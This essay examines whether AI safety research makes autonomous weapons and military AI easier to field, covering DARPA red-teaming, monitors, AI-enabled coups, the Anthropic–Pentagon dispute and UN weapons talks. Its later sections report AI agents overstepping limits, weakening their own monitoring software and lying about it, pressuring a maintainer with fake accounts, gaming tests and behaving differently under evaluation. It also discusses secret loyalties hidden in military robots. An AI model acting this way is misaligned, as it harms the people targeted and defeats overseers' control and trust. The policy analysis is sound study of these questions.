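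The team attacks autonomous ground vehicles and aircraft in exercises that each last at least a week. It can combine printed patches, electronic warfare and hacking. DARPA varies how much the attackers know about the target, from full access to the model to almost none. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the programme "is not interested in defense", though the red team will tell the defenders what it finds. Participants need secret clearances and must get DARPA's approval before they publish, so outsiders may learn little about the results. The programme is also small for its goals. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a contract of $3.9 million.

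Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages SABER, wants it to change how the Pentagon buys, tests and fields AI. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) adds that success would let soldiers trust the AI to complete their mission. This fits the worry that research creates trust and trust leads to use. But Bastian's reason for starting the programme supports the counter-argument. He said nobody had a well-developed way to check battlefield AI systems that were already deployed. The Pentagon had therefore fielded them before it could find out how easily an enemy would fool them.

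### What companies study

AI companies also do research that could follow the same route. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The table regroups 71 of them by what the research might do for a commander. The other nine are on topics that fit no single row, such as honesty and power-seeking.

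| What the research does | Topics of the papers | Papers | Likely effect on fielding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes faults | Human feedback, robustness | 41 | Speeds it up where faults are the obstacle |
| Reveals faults | Interpretability, safety evaluations | 28 | Delays bad systems and certifies good ones |
| Limits the damage of a fault | Control of AI that nobody fully trusts | 0 | Makes a less reliable system acceptable |
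| Restricts use | Unlearning, which removes dangerous abilities | 2 | Blocks some uses and may ease approval of others |

More than half of the 80 papers are therefore in the group most likely to make a weapon easier to field. The counts omit unpublished work and are more than two years old. They also understate research on restricting use, because companies use human feedback to teach models to refuse requests as well as to be helpful.

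### Research that removes faults

Engineers can make a classifier more robust by altering pictures of tanks as an enemy might, labelling them correctly and adding them to the training data. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) describes a measure of reliability called the number of "nines". A system that succeeds with probability p has −log₁₀(1 − p) nines, so 90 per cent is one nine, 99 per cent is two and 99.9 per cent is three.

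Suppose an army will field a drone only if it picks the right target in at least 99 per cent of attacks. Research that raises the figure from 90 to 97 per cent leaves the drone in storage, but a further improvement to 99 per cent puts it into service. If the army then makes 1,000 attacks a year with it, about ten will hit the wrong target, where previously there were none. Raising accuracy to 99.9 per cent would cut the ten to one, provided the army made no additional attacks.

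Hendrycks and Mazeika also treat risk as roughly the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. Robustness reduces vulnerability, but a commander can offset the gain by increasing exposure, for example by flying more missions or striking closer to civilians.

Steerability research addresses a different fault, which is that a capable system may pursue the wrong objective. The most common method for language models is to have people compare a model's answers, then train the model to give more of the kind they prefer. Researchers first developed this as a safety technique, but it also made the models much more useful.

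The training can have two different aims, making a model helpful and keeping it from doing harm. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes how OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to avoid harm. Between the two stages, a tester posed as a radical opponent of AI who wanted to slow its progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them.

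An army would value the first stage more than the second, because a planning assistant that understands an order and carries it out faithfully is easier to field than one that strays from its task, whether or not the order is lawful. Research that removes faults is therefore the best support for the worry that safety work makes military use more likely, at least where faults are what keep a system out of service.

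### Research that reveals faults

Interpretability researchers might discover, for example, that a drone recognises tanks partly by the mud around them and would miss a tank on a road. Test and evaluation teams can find the same fault by testing the drone against tanks on roads, but neither method repairs it.

The effect of such findings depends on what an army would have done without them. Suppose an army owns ten models of drone. Five attack the wrong target 1 per cent of the time and five do so 9 per cent of the time, but nobody knows which are which, so the best estimate for each is 5 per cent. A cautious army that tolerates at most 3 per cent fields none, while an eager army that tolerates 6 per cent fields all ten. If the eager army makes 100 attacks with each model, 50 of the 1,000 attacks hit the wrong target.

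Tests then identify the five good models, and both armies field only those. Each army now makes five wrong attacks in 500. Testing has cut the eager army's wrong attacks by nine tenths, but it has also led the cautious army, which had made none, to make five.

The Pentagon resembles both the eager army and the cautious one. Hegseth's AI strategy shows eagerness, while the slow progress of weapons that choose their own targets suggests caution. Better tests could therefore remove some bad software from command systems while also bringing autonomous weapons closer to service. NSPM-11 gave officials until 3 October 2026 to propose standard methods for testing national security AI, and it also calls for plans for a dedicated test range.

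Supporters of interpretability research present it as a way to increase the use of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends it so that the United States can field AI in high-stakes settings with "justified confidence". The memo cites a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on AI, a body created by Congress, that leaders will not adopt AI systems that are unpredictable and often fail to work as designed. It also proposes that agencies favor interpretable systems when they buy AI, which would delay opaque systems and reward companies that can explain theirs.

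A bad weapon can also pass its tests. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a model that engineers train on many landscapes but check only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time they adjust the model to do better in those checks, they may make it worse in the tropics, and nobody notices until soldiers use it there. Learning systems can even exploit the test. Guest and colleagues recall a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so the people judging it thought it had succeeded. Guest and colleagues call the result a false sense of security. For a weapon, this is worse than having no test, because an army then fields a system it would otherwise have kept in storage.

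### Research that limits the damage

Monitoring software can detect when a model is facing something unlike its training data. For example, a drone trained in woodland might detect that a desert is unfamiliar and return control to its operator, or abandon the attack if the radio link is down. Hendrycks and Mazeika call this kind of monitoring anomaly detection and suggest that it could trigger a fail-safe, a feature that makes a system fail harmlessly.

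A commander may reject a drone that errs in 10 per cent of attacks, but if a monitor stops eight in ten of those errors, only 2 per cent of planned attacks go wrong. The monitor will also stop some good attacks. If soldiers find that it stops too many, they may lower its sensitivity or switch it off. An army that fielded the drone because of the monitor could then have an error rate of up to 10 per cent again.

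A dependable off-switch has a similar effect, but it matters who controls it. Guest and colleagues recommend that developers keep the ability to correct a deployment that proves dangerous, for instance by running the model on their own computers and letting customers use it over a network. Under NSPM-11, however, agencies must ensure that no company can disable a system on which US forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The memorandum is thus meant to give the armed forces control of these systems while denying much of that control to the supplier. This is a sensible precaution against a supplier that might cut off soldiers in battle, but it also prevents a supplier from acting on its own if it recognises a fault before the Pentagon does.

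### Research that restricts use

Developers can train a language model to refuse requests, as chatbots do when asked for help with a biological weapon, or use unlearning to make the model less capable of the task. These methods could reduce military use directly. For example, a targeting assistant might refuse to put a hospital on a strike list, or to plan attacks at all.

An army that finds such limits inconvenient will look for a model without them. Nguyen describes a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits written into a contract rather than trained into a model. Anthropic would not allow its AI to be used for lethal autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded use for all lawful purposes, designated the company a supply-chain risk and turned to other suppliers. An army with its own copy of a model can also retrain it to comply. Refusal training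 therefore restrains outsiders, such as criminals using a public chatbot, much better than it restrains the model's owner.

Some restrictions may make a weapon easier to field. Military lawyers would more readily approve a drone that reliably avoided attacking anything marked with a red cross, and Arkin proposed ethical limits on robots partly so that they could fight lawfully. The restriction would prevent attacks on marked targets, but it would also help the army get approval to use the drone against other targets. Whether it reduced harm overall would depend on how many attacks the army would have made without the drone.

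### From language models to drones

Much of the companies' research concerns language models, which most small drones don't carry. DARPA officials told companies interested in SABER to assume that a drone has a small discriminative model, which sorts what its sensors detect into categories, and no generative model. When asked whether experience attacking language models would count, the officials said some of it could probably transfer.

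How much safety research transfers to weapons depends on the method. Anomaly detection carries over well, as does robustness research, since many of the standard attacks and defences in that field were first developed on image classifiers. Human feedback is less useful for a classifier, which learns from labelled pictures and receives no instructions, although it can help train the software that moves a robot. Training a model to refuse harmful requests hardly carries over. A model that only labels a vehicle a tank or a bus receives no information about who ordered the attack or why, so engineers would have to put the restriction elsewhere, for example in a map of areas where a drone must not strike.

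Many command systems, by contrast, now include language models, so nearly all of the companies' methods apply to them. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, developers had by 2024 demonstrated Defense Llama, which Scale AI developed in the United States, and ChatBIT, which is linked to China's armed forces. Both were adapted from models that Meta had released openly. A safety improvement in an open civilian model can therefore reach rival armies at about the same time, without either army paying for the research.

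For now, alignment research on language models is more likely to increase the use of software that recommends targets than the use of drones that choose their own. Robustness research affects both. This difference may not last, because DARPA's assumption about drones dates from March 2025 and larger models will fit on small computers as hardware improves.

### The dangerous valley

Researchers have also debated whether safety work in general speeds up deployment. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that attempts to make a model safer often make it more capable too, a side effect they call a capabilities externality. For instance, one way to make a model more truthful is to make it more accurate, which also makes it better at other tasks. They advise researchers to measure both effects and to prefer work that improves safety without adding general capabilities.

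Research on anomaly detection can make AI models safer without making them more capable. More accurate image models tend to be better at noticing unfamiliar pictures, but researchers can also improve detection without improving accuracy. Such research can still make a weapon easier to field. A monitor that calls off doubtful attacks doesn't make a drone more capable, but it may be what persuades an official to approve the drone.

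Hendrycks and Mazeika consider the objection that safety work will create a false impression of safety and so lead to earlier deployment. They replied in 2022 that many companies had no credible safety efforts, but that the field should guard against this in future. They address only part of the worry, because a correct impression of safety could also lead to earlier deployment.

Guest and colleagues argue that a developer will not deploy a very unsafe system, because a disaster would do the developer too much harm. Deploying a very safe system is good for nearly everyone. Between the two is a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for the developer to gain from deploying it but not for society to gain, because other people bear part of the harm from a disaster.

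The same reasoning applies to an army. Suppose fielding a weapon gives the army 10 units of benefit and benefits nobody else. A disaster would do 200 units of harm in total, 50 of them to the army.

| Chance of disaster | Army's expected gain from fielding | Does the army field it? | Expected effect on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per cent | −2.5 | No | 0 |
| 10 per cent | 5 | Yes | −10 |
| 2 per cent | 9 | Yes | 6 |

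The army fields the weapon once the chance of disaster is below 20 per cent, but society gains only if the chance is below 5 per cent. The valley is the range between 5 and 20 per cent. It would shrink if the army bore more of the loss from a disaster, for example because courts prosecuted officers for reckless attacks. If the army's loss were 100 instead of 50, it would wait until the chance was below 10 per cent. Like Trammell's model, the example leaves out the people a weapon kills when it works as intended.

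The problem here is that the army's interests differ from everyone else's. The U-shaped curve in Trammell's model doesn't depend on such a difference, since a disaster can become more likely there even though it harms only the army. Guest and colleagues suggest government licences for risky AI, since a government's interests may be closer to the public's than a company's are. But the government is usually the customer for a weapon, and most of the harm may fall on foreigners. A licence from the defence ministry would then do little to bring the army's interests closer to everyone else's.

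Guest and colleagues still regard alignment work as extremely valuable and expect careful institutions to avoid most of these problems. They also suggest that researchers could try to make defence officials more reluctant to use AI by pointing out how unreliable it is. This would work only if unreliability deters officials, and it would become less effective as the systems improve.

The AI Now Institute makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the safety research needed for weapons is missing. It argues that the AI safety field has been silent about the use of AI in war, where the stakes are highest. Developers choose their own standards, corporate and military secrecy keeps outsiders from checking the results, and many evaluations have little to do with situations where a failure kills people. In older safety engineering, a developer first states exactly what a system is for, then provides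 evidence that it is dependable enough for that use. A high score on a general test of AI ability does not provide that evidence.

If the institute is right, the second link is weaker than it looks, because research labelled "safety" may do little to make a weapon dependable. But the institute wants a moratorium on military AI only until rigorous evidence provides sufficient assurance, so researchers who produced that evidence would remove the reason for the moratorium. Someone who shares the worry would need another reason for restraint once the systems passed their tests.

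### Whom the weapon obeys

A more reliable weapon also carries out bad orders more reliably. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem". A principal is the person or organisation whose intentions a system follows, and if that principal wants to misuse the system, better alignment makes the misuse easier.

Soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, which partly safeguards against leaders who would misuse an army. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in the Soviet Union, an elite KGB unit did not carry out its orders to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. The safeguard sometimes fails. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but the Chinese army removed him and other officers led his troops into the city.

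People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. A head of state or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person. The people who build the AI might also give military robots a secret loyalty that no security test detects and that becomes apparent only after deployment. Or a few insiders might keep for themselves AI that is better than any human at strategy, hacking and designing weapons, and use it to gain power until they could stage a coup.

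A plotter whose robots failed half the time or ignored orders would be taking a great risk. Research that makes the robots dependable removes that obstacle, even if the researchers only meant to prevent accidents. Ordinary reliability tests would not find a secret loyalty, since a robot could perform perfectly until it received a particular signal.

Some of the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose rely on safety research. They want AI developers to set and enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties and give several parties access to the most capable ones. The audits would need interpretability and red-teaming, and the rules would need models that refuse some orders from powerful people. They also want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee the leading projects more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several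 independent suppliers.

Using several AI suppliers may protect a government against coups less than it seems to. Governments have long tried to prevent coups by dividing armed power among rival forces. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) argues that doing the same with AI helps only if no single coalition can block every way of regaining control. For example, three suppliers would offer little protection if all their systems ran in one data centre that the plotters controlled. The paper also draws on research that treats coups as coordination problems, in which units are more likely to comply with the side that appears to be in control. A machine that obeys whoever holds the right code would comply regardless of which side appeared to be in control.

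NSPM-11 relies on the chain of command, which it defines as authority exercised "to accomplish a lawful objective". Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, approves of holding commanders accountable but warns that accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances. A weapon that can be steered to follow the commander's intent does not add a check on the commander.

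Engineers could try to train weapons to refuse unlawful orders. Such a weapon would have to tell a lawful attack from a massacre with incomplete information and an enemy trying to deceive it, which takes more reliability than recognising a tank. Its designers would also have to prevent commanders from removing this safeguard, or it would be gone when it was most needed. Today's drones still depend on pilots, mechanics and suppliers, any of whom can refuse to take part in a coup. As software takes over their work, the need for machines that can refuse grows.

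## Is unreliability a good reason to refuse or ban autonomous weapons?

People who object to autonomous weapons may mean that today's software makes too many mistakes, or that no machine should decide whom to kill, however well it performs. The first objection no longer applies once engineers fix the mistakes. If most of the resistance rests on it, the third link of the worry is sound, and little else will restrain the use of these weapons once they are reliable. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic raised the objection about mistakes with the Pentagon, and lost most of its military business as a result.

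### What Anthropic refused

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told the company to replace all its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

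Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, was "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not oppose such weapons on principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon with research to make the models more reliable. But he also wrote that the weapons needed oversight and "proper guardrails, which don't exist today", a condition that better software alone would not meet.

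His main objection to mass surveillance was that it is incompatible with democratic values. More capable AI makes that problem worse by letting a government assemble scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Progress in AI therefore weakens Anthropic's case against autonomous weapons but strengthens its case against mass surveillance.

Anthropic was proposing roughly the sequence that people worry about, in which researchers make AI reliable enough for weapons and the armed forces then use it. The company would consider this a good outcome, given proper oversight, because it wants democracies to be able to defend themselves.

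The Pentagon did not accept the research offer, but this is only weak evidence that it does not care about reliability. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon has said it did not intend to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon also already pays for similar research through DARPA.

Hegseth objected to a supplier having any say. At a meeting on 24 February, he told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that the company's concerns were "understandable", but that the Pentagon had many other vendors and none of them would ever hold a veto over it. An official also claimed that Anthropic's leaders had once suggested the Pentagon could call them for permission to make an exception. If that is accurate, Hegseth had a point, because a commander facing an incoming missile cannot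 wait for a supplier's permission. Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide which weapons a country uses.

A supplier is nevertheless better placed to refuse on grounds of unreliability than for any other reason. A company that makes helicopter engines tells the army how much weight they can lift, and this isn't seen as a veto over military decisions. Amodei made a similar argument in a January email, writing that the limits came from knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and that he was not second-guessing the military. The comparison is imperfect because an army may overload an engine at its own risk, whereas Anthropic wanted a contract that forbade the use.

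### From a contract dispute to a security risk

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He formally applied the label on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court.

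The California court ruled for Anthropic on 27 August, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. The court also found that Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 procurement law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic has no remote switch, but it shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. The judges thought the Pentagon could not be expected to keep using old versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented,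 arguing that the law covers deception and subversion, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the designation stands in the meantime. By mid-November the court had not decided, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

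Unpredictability came up in the appeals court too, but as an argument against Anthropic. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both voted for the Pentagon. The government conceded that the same description fits any model the Pentagon might buy instead. So unpredictability helped justify excluding one supplier, but it did not stop the Pentagon from using frontier models.

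### What the refusal changed in practice

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The published part of the contract allows use for all lawful purposes. It adds that the models will not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, not on board weapons. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's reported safety measures as "safety theater". Elon Musk's xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard a few days earlier.

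OpenAI's condition about autonomous weapons does not depend on how reliable its models are, so it could still apply as the models improve. But it forbids only what the government's own rules already forbid, and the Pentagon can rewrite or waive Directive 3000.09. If the Pentagon did either, the contract would allow more even though its wording had not changed.

Anthropic's refusal is not known to have stopped or delayed any weapon. Amodei wrote that, as far as the company knew, its two exceptions had not held back the military's adoption of Claude. Anthropic also could not verify that the military kept to the exceptions, because it could not see how the military used the model. The exceptions did not cover software that recommends targets to people, and Claude was still part of the Maven targeting system when the war with Iran began, the day after Trump's order.

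Suppose a supplier's model would attack the wrong target in 20 of the 1,000 attacks an army makes each year, while its nearest rival's model would do so in 30. If the supplier refuses to provide its model and the army switches to the rival at once, the refusal leads to ten more wrongful attacks every year. If the switch takes a year, during which the army makes no such attacks, the refusal keeps the total number of wrongful attacks lower until the end of the third year, when both totals reach 60, and makes it higher afterwards. A refusal that rivals do not join therefore mostly delays the use of such models. Its value depends on what happens during the delay, such as whether Congress passes a law or the rival improves its model.

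A company can have reasons to refuse besides the consequences. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would not "knowingly provide a product that puts America's warfighters and civilians at risk". Similarly, a doctor may be right to decline to perform a dangerous operation even if another surgeon agrees to do it, and the refusal therefore doesn't protect the patient.

A refusal would do more if other companies joined it. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers. Their support has not changed OpenAI's or Google's terms. Refusing also carries risks. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. Judge Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands "or risk being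 designated a national security threat".

The government has also changed its contracts to make refusal harder. Hegseth's January strategy already required an "any lawful use" clause in AI contracts. In NSPM-11, the government promises to work more closely with AI companies as long as they comply with the Pentagon's demands, according to *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (Freedberg, 2026).

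Under these rules a company can still decline to sign. Once it has signed, the memorandum bars it from disabling deployed models or altering them without approval, so if it later finds that its model behaves dangerously, it can only warn the Pentagon. Several developers made such late discoveries in the summer of 2026.

### Are frontier models still too unreliable?

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examined four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had behaved in a misaligned way, discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt to hide what they did.

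In July, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported no resulting harm. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how the institute's researchers later replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

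OpenAI had similar problems. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 700 of the company's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation that was supposed to keep them isolated. According to ABC News (October 2026), OpenAI that month described two cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so.

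These reports support Amodei's conclusion, but they concern steerability and controllability more than reliability in the narrow sense. The models were good at their tasks but bad at keeping within limits. A weapon with the same faults might destroy every target it attacked but carry on outside its assigned area because it had misjudged where the exercise ended. If it also weakened its own monitoring, the operator might find out too late to stop it.

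The British replay also shows why an army can't rely on questioning a model about the laws of war. The model might give excellent answers and still act differently in the field. The army would have to judge it by its behaviour in realistic trials, and those results are becoming harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but their outputs also mentioned more often that they were being tested. The fall in attacks may mean that the models have become safer, or that they have become better at recognising a test.

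None of these tests involved a weapon. The institute had switched off some of the model's safeguards, and security tests reward breaking into systems, so the results do not give an error rate for ordinary use. They also reveal little about most drones, which carry small image classifiers that cannot create fake accounts or plan an intrusion. Amodei's claim was about frontier models. A company that sells a simple target-recognition program would need separate evidence to make the same claim about its product, and an army could build an autonomous weapon without a frontier model.

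Amodei's statement also does not specify what error rate would be low enough, under which conditions, or compared with whom. A developer that wants its refusal to withstand commercial pressure should publish these criteria in advance. Otherwise it will have to decide what "reliable enough" means while a customer is waiting and a competitor has already agreed.

### Failings or dignity

In *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* (2019), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer observed that the campaign to ban these weapons relied heavily on the principle of distinction, the rule that attackers must tell soldiers from civilians. Campaigners argued that states should prohibit autonomous weapons because machines could not do this well enough. Rosert and Sauer thought that if machines learned to tell the difference, the reason for the ban would disappear, and that supporters of the weapons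 could present each improvement as an answer to their critics.

Some opponents of autonomous weapons base their case mainly on human dignity. They argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to end a life, and that when it selects a person to kill, it reduces that person to a pattern in its data. On this view, soldiers as well as civilians are wronged, and the wrong is the same whether or not the machine identifies its victim correctly, so improving the software cannot remove it.

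The usual reply to the dignity argument is that war has never treated its victims with much dignity. An artillery crew firing at a grid square knows nothing about the people there, and a person has no obvious reason to prefer being killed by a shell to being killed by a drone. Defenders of the argument can answer that someone decided to shell that place and can be held to account for it. But a commander who sends an autonomous drone into an area has also made a decision, so the difference may be one of degree. Amanda Sharkey (2019), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, sympathises with the argument but advises against relying on it alone, partly because people mean different things by dignity.

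The question is harder if the machines do become better than soldiers. Suppose autonomous drones would kill 50 civilians in a campaign where soldiers would kill 100. Someone who opposes the drones purely on grounds of dignity has to hold that how enemy soldiers die matters more than the lives of the 50 civilians the drones would spare. Some philosophers would accept this, as they accept that doctors may not kill one patient to save five, but many voters would not.

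Rosert and Sauer are right that the argument from unreliability weakens as the weapons improve. They still have reason to value it, because it persuades people who reject the moral argument, including officers who simply want weapons that work. Opponents can honestly use both arguments if they say from the start that reliability would not settle the matter. Anthropic could not say this, because reliability would largely settle the matter for Anthropic.

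### Whether better machines ought to fight

The roboticist Ronald Arkin draws the opposite conclusion from the same possibility. Robots feel no fear and need not protect themselves. If they came to break the laws of war less often than soldiers do, Arkin thinks armies would have a duty to use them, because continuing to send soldiers would mean accepting avoidable civilian deaths. He has also supported a moratorium until researchers can show that the machines meet this standard, so he and Anthropic disagree less than one would expect from their reputations.

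The argument is strong where a robot takes a soldier's place in an attack that would have happened anyway, but weaker if robots also make new attacks possible. Arkin's comparison also omits a third choice, a soldier operating an armed drone from a safe distance. That soldier doesn't need to shoot first in self-defence either, and software could warn them about civilians without choosing targets. This would keep most of the advantages Arkin lists, along with a person's judgement, but it relies on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

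It would also be hard to establish that a machine outperforms soldiers. Testers can count how often it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, but the laws of war also forbid attacks in which the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Experienced lawyers disagree about such cases, so testers have no agreed answers to score the machine against. A test could show that the machine follows one army's view of what is excessive, which would be useful to that army but wouldn't show that the machine follows the law better than people do.

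### The Red Cross's two prohibitions

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict. Technical progress can remove that objection, but not the ICRC's objections to autonomous weapons that target people, which it wants prohibited however predictable they are. It would allow autonomous weapons against other targets, within limits.

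The first prohibition is needed because a commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit cannot direct it at a lawful target. ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives three reasons for prohibiting weapons that target people. First, a soldier who is wounded, sick or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a machine would not risk attacking such people. Second, police might adopt the weapons, although human rights law allows officers to use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups or criminals might acquire or modify the weapons.

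Better software could reduce the risk to soldiers who surrender, if it learned to recognise a raised hand or a dropped rifle, although enemies might then fake surrender to stop an attack. But it would worsen the dangers of police use and proliferation, because a machine that reliably finds and kills a particular kind of person is more useful to a repressive government than one that often misses. The ICRC's case for this prohibition would therefore still hold if the weapons became more reliable, without relying on an agreed idea of dignity.

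Critics can reply that it is strange to distinguish between people and objects, since a drone that destroys a tank also kills its crew, who are as human as the infantry walking beside it. The ICRC answers that the distinction rests on identification, because a tank is a military target by its nature and remains one, whereas a civilian bus that carried troops in the morning may be taking children home in the afternoon. It would therefore also restrict autonomous weapons to objects such as tanks, warships and radars.

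Enforcement is a more serious problem. The same drone could attack vehicles or people depending on its list of targets, and an army could change that list minutes before launch without leaving any sign that an inspector could find.

### What the UN draft rests on

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts adopted a report listing the elements of a possible agreement.

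The final wording discussed in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The article points out that this covers anything capable of working in that way. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated", but the final wording requires only that they operate together. A distant sensor or an image-analysis program might therefore count as part of an autonomous weapon if it can supply data to one. The rules would then cover some software that now only advises people.

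The table sorts provisions of the draft the experts took into their September session, plus two that the ICRC wanted to add. The provisions come from the ICRC's paper, and the last column is an inference from their wording.

| Provision | In the draft? | What it rests on | Effect of more reliable weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use where the effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires | Yes | Predictability | It forbids fewer weapons |
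| Tests in realistic and varied conditions, and functions that are adequately predictable and reliable | Yes | Predictability | More weapons pass |
| Human judgement and control, with specific measures | Yes | Human control | It still applies |
| No weapons that target people | No | Risk of unlawful killing and misuse, or dignity | It would still apply |
| Only targets that are military by nature | No, removed from earlier drafts | Difficulty of knowing how an object is being used | It would still apply |

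The draft thus relied on predictability and human control. It left out the ban on targeting people, which the dignity argument would most clearly require. If weapons became fully predictable, human control would be the main restraint left in the text, and its strength would depend on how much control states had to keep. A government might argue that a weapon that never errs needs very little human control. The specific measures therefore matter, and the ICRC urged states to keep them.

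In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Lex International, 2026), Løvold writes that the two countries had the report heavily watered down in September. Human Rights Watch, in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), also thought the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

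### The November conference

The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Halfway through the week, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to a count by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a ban (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Løvold describes how the majority weakened the proposal to keep Russia and the United States on board, giving up the word "protocol" and accepting an instrument with both binding and non-binding elements. Russia's head of delegation reportedly had no authority to agree to any negotiations. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to both terms, and by 3:30 they had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus,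 an instrument" whose content and legal force remain undecided. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes the failure to agree on one to Russian and American opposition.

The third link of the worry is therefore fairly strong for the United States and Russia at present. No treaty specifically prohibits either country from fielding a reliable autonomous weapon, and each can block such a treaty in the CCW. American companies that sell AI to the Pentagon have largely accepted its terms. The general laws of war restrict how a dependable weapon may be used but do not ban it. The remaining limits in the United States are mostly policies, which have restrained American forces before but which a president can change. Much less is publicly known about Russia's rules for its own forces.

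Other states could still write a treaty without the two objectors, as they did with anti-personnel landmines in 1997. That treaty bans mines even if they work perfectly. The United States and Russia never joined it, and in 2025 five of Russia's neighbours (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided to leave because they feared an invasion. A ban on autonomous weapons based on dignity would still be justified if the software improved, but a government could still abandon it if it believed it needed the weapons to survive.
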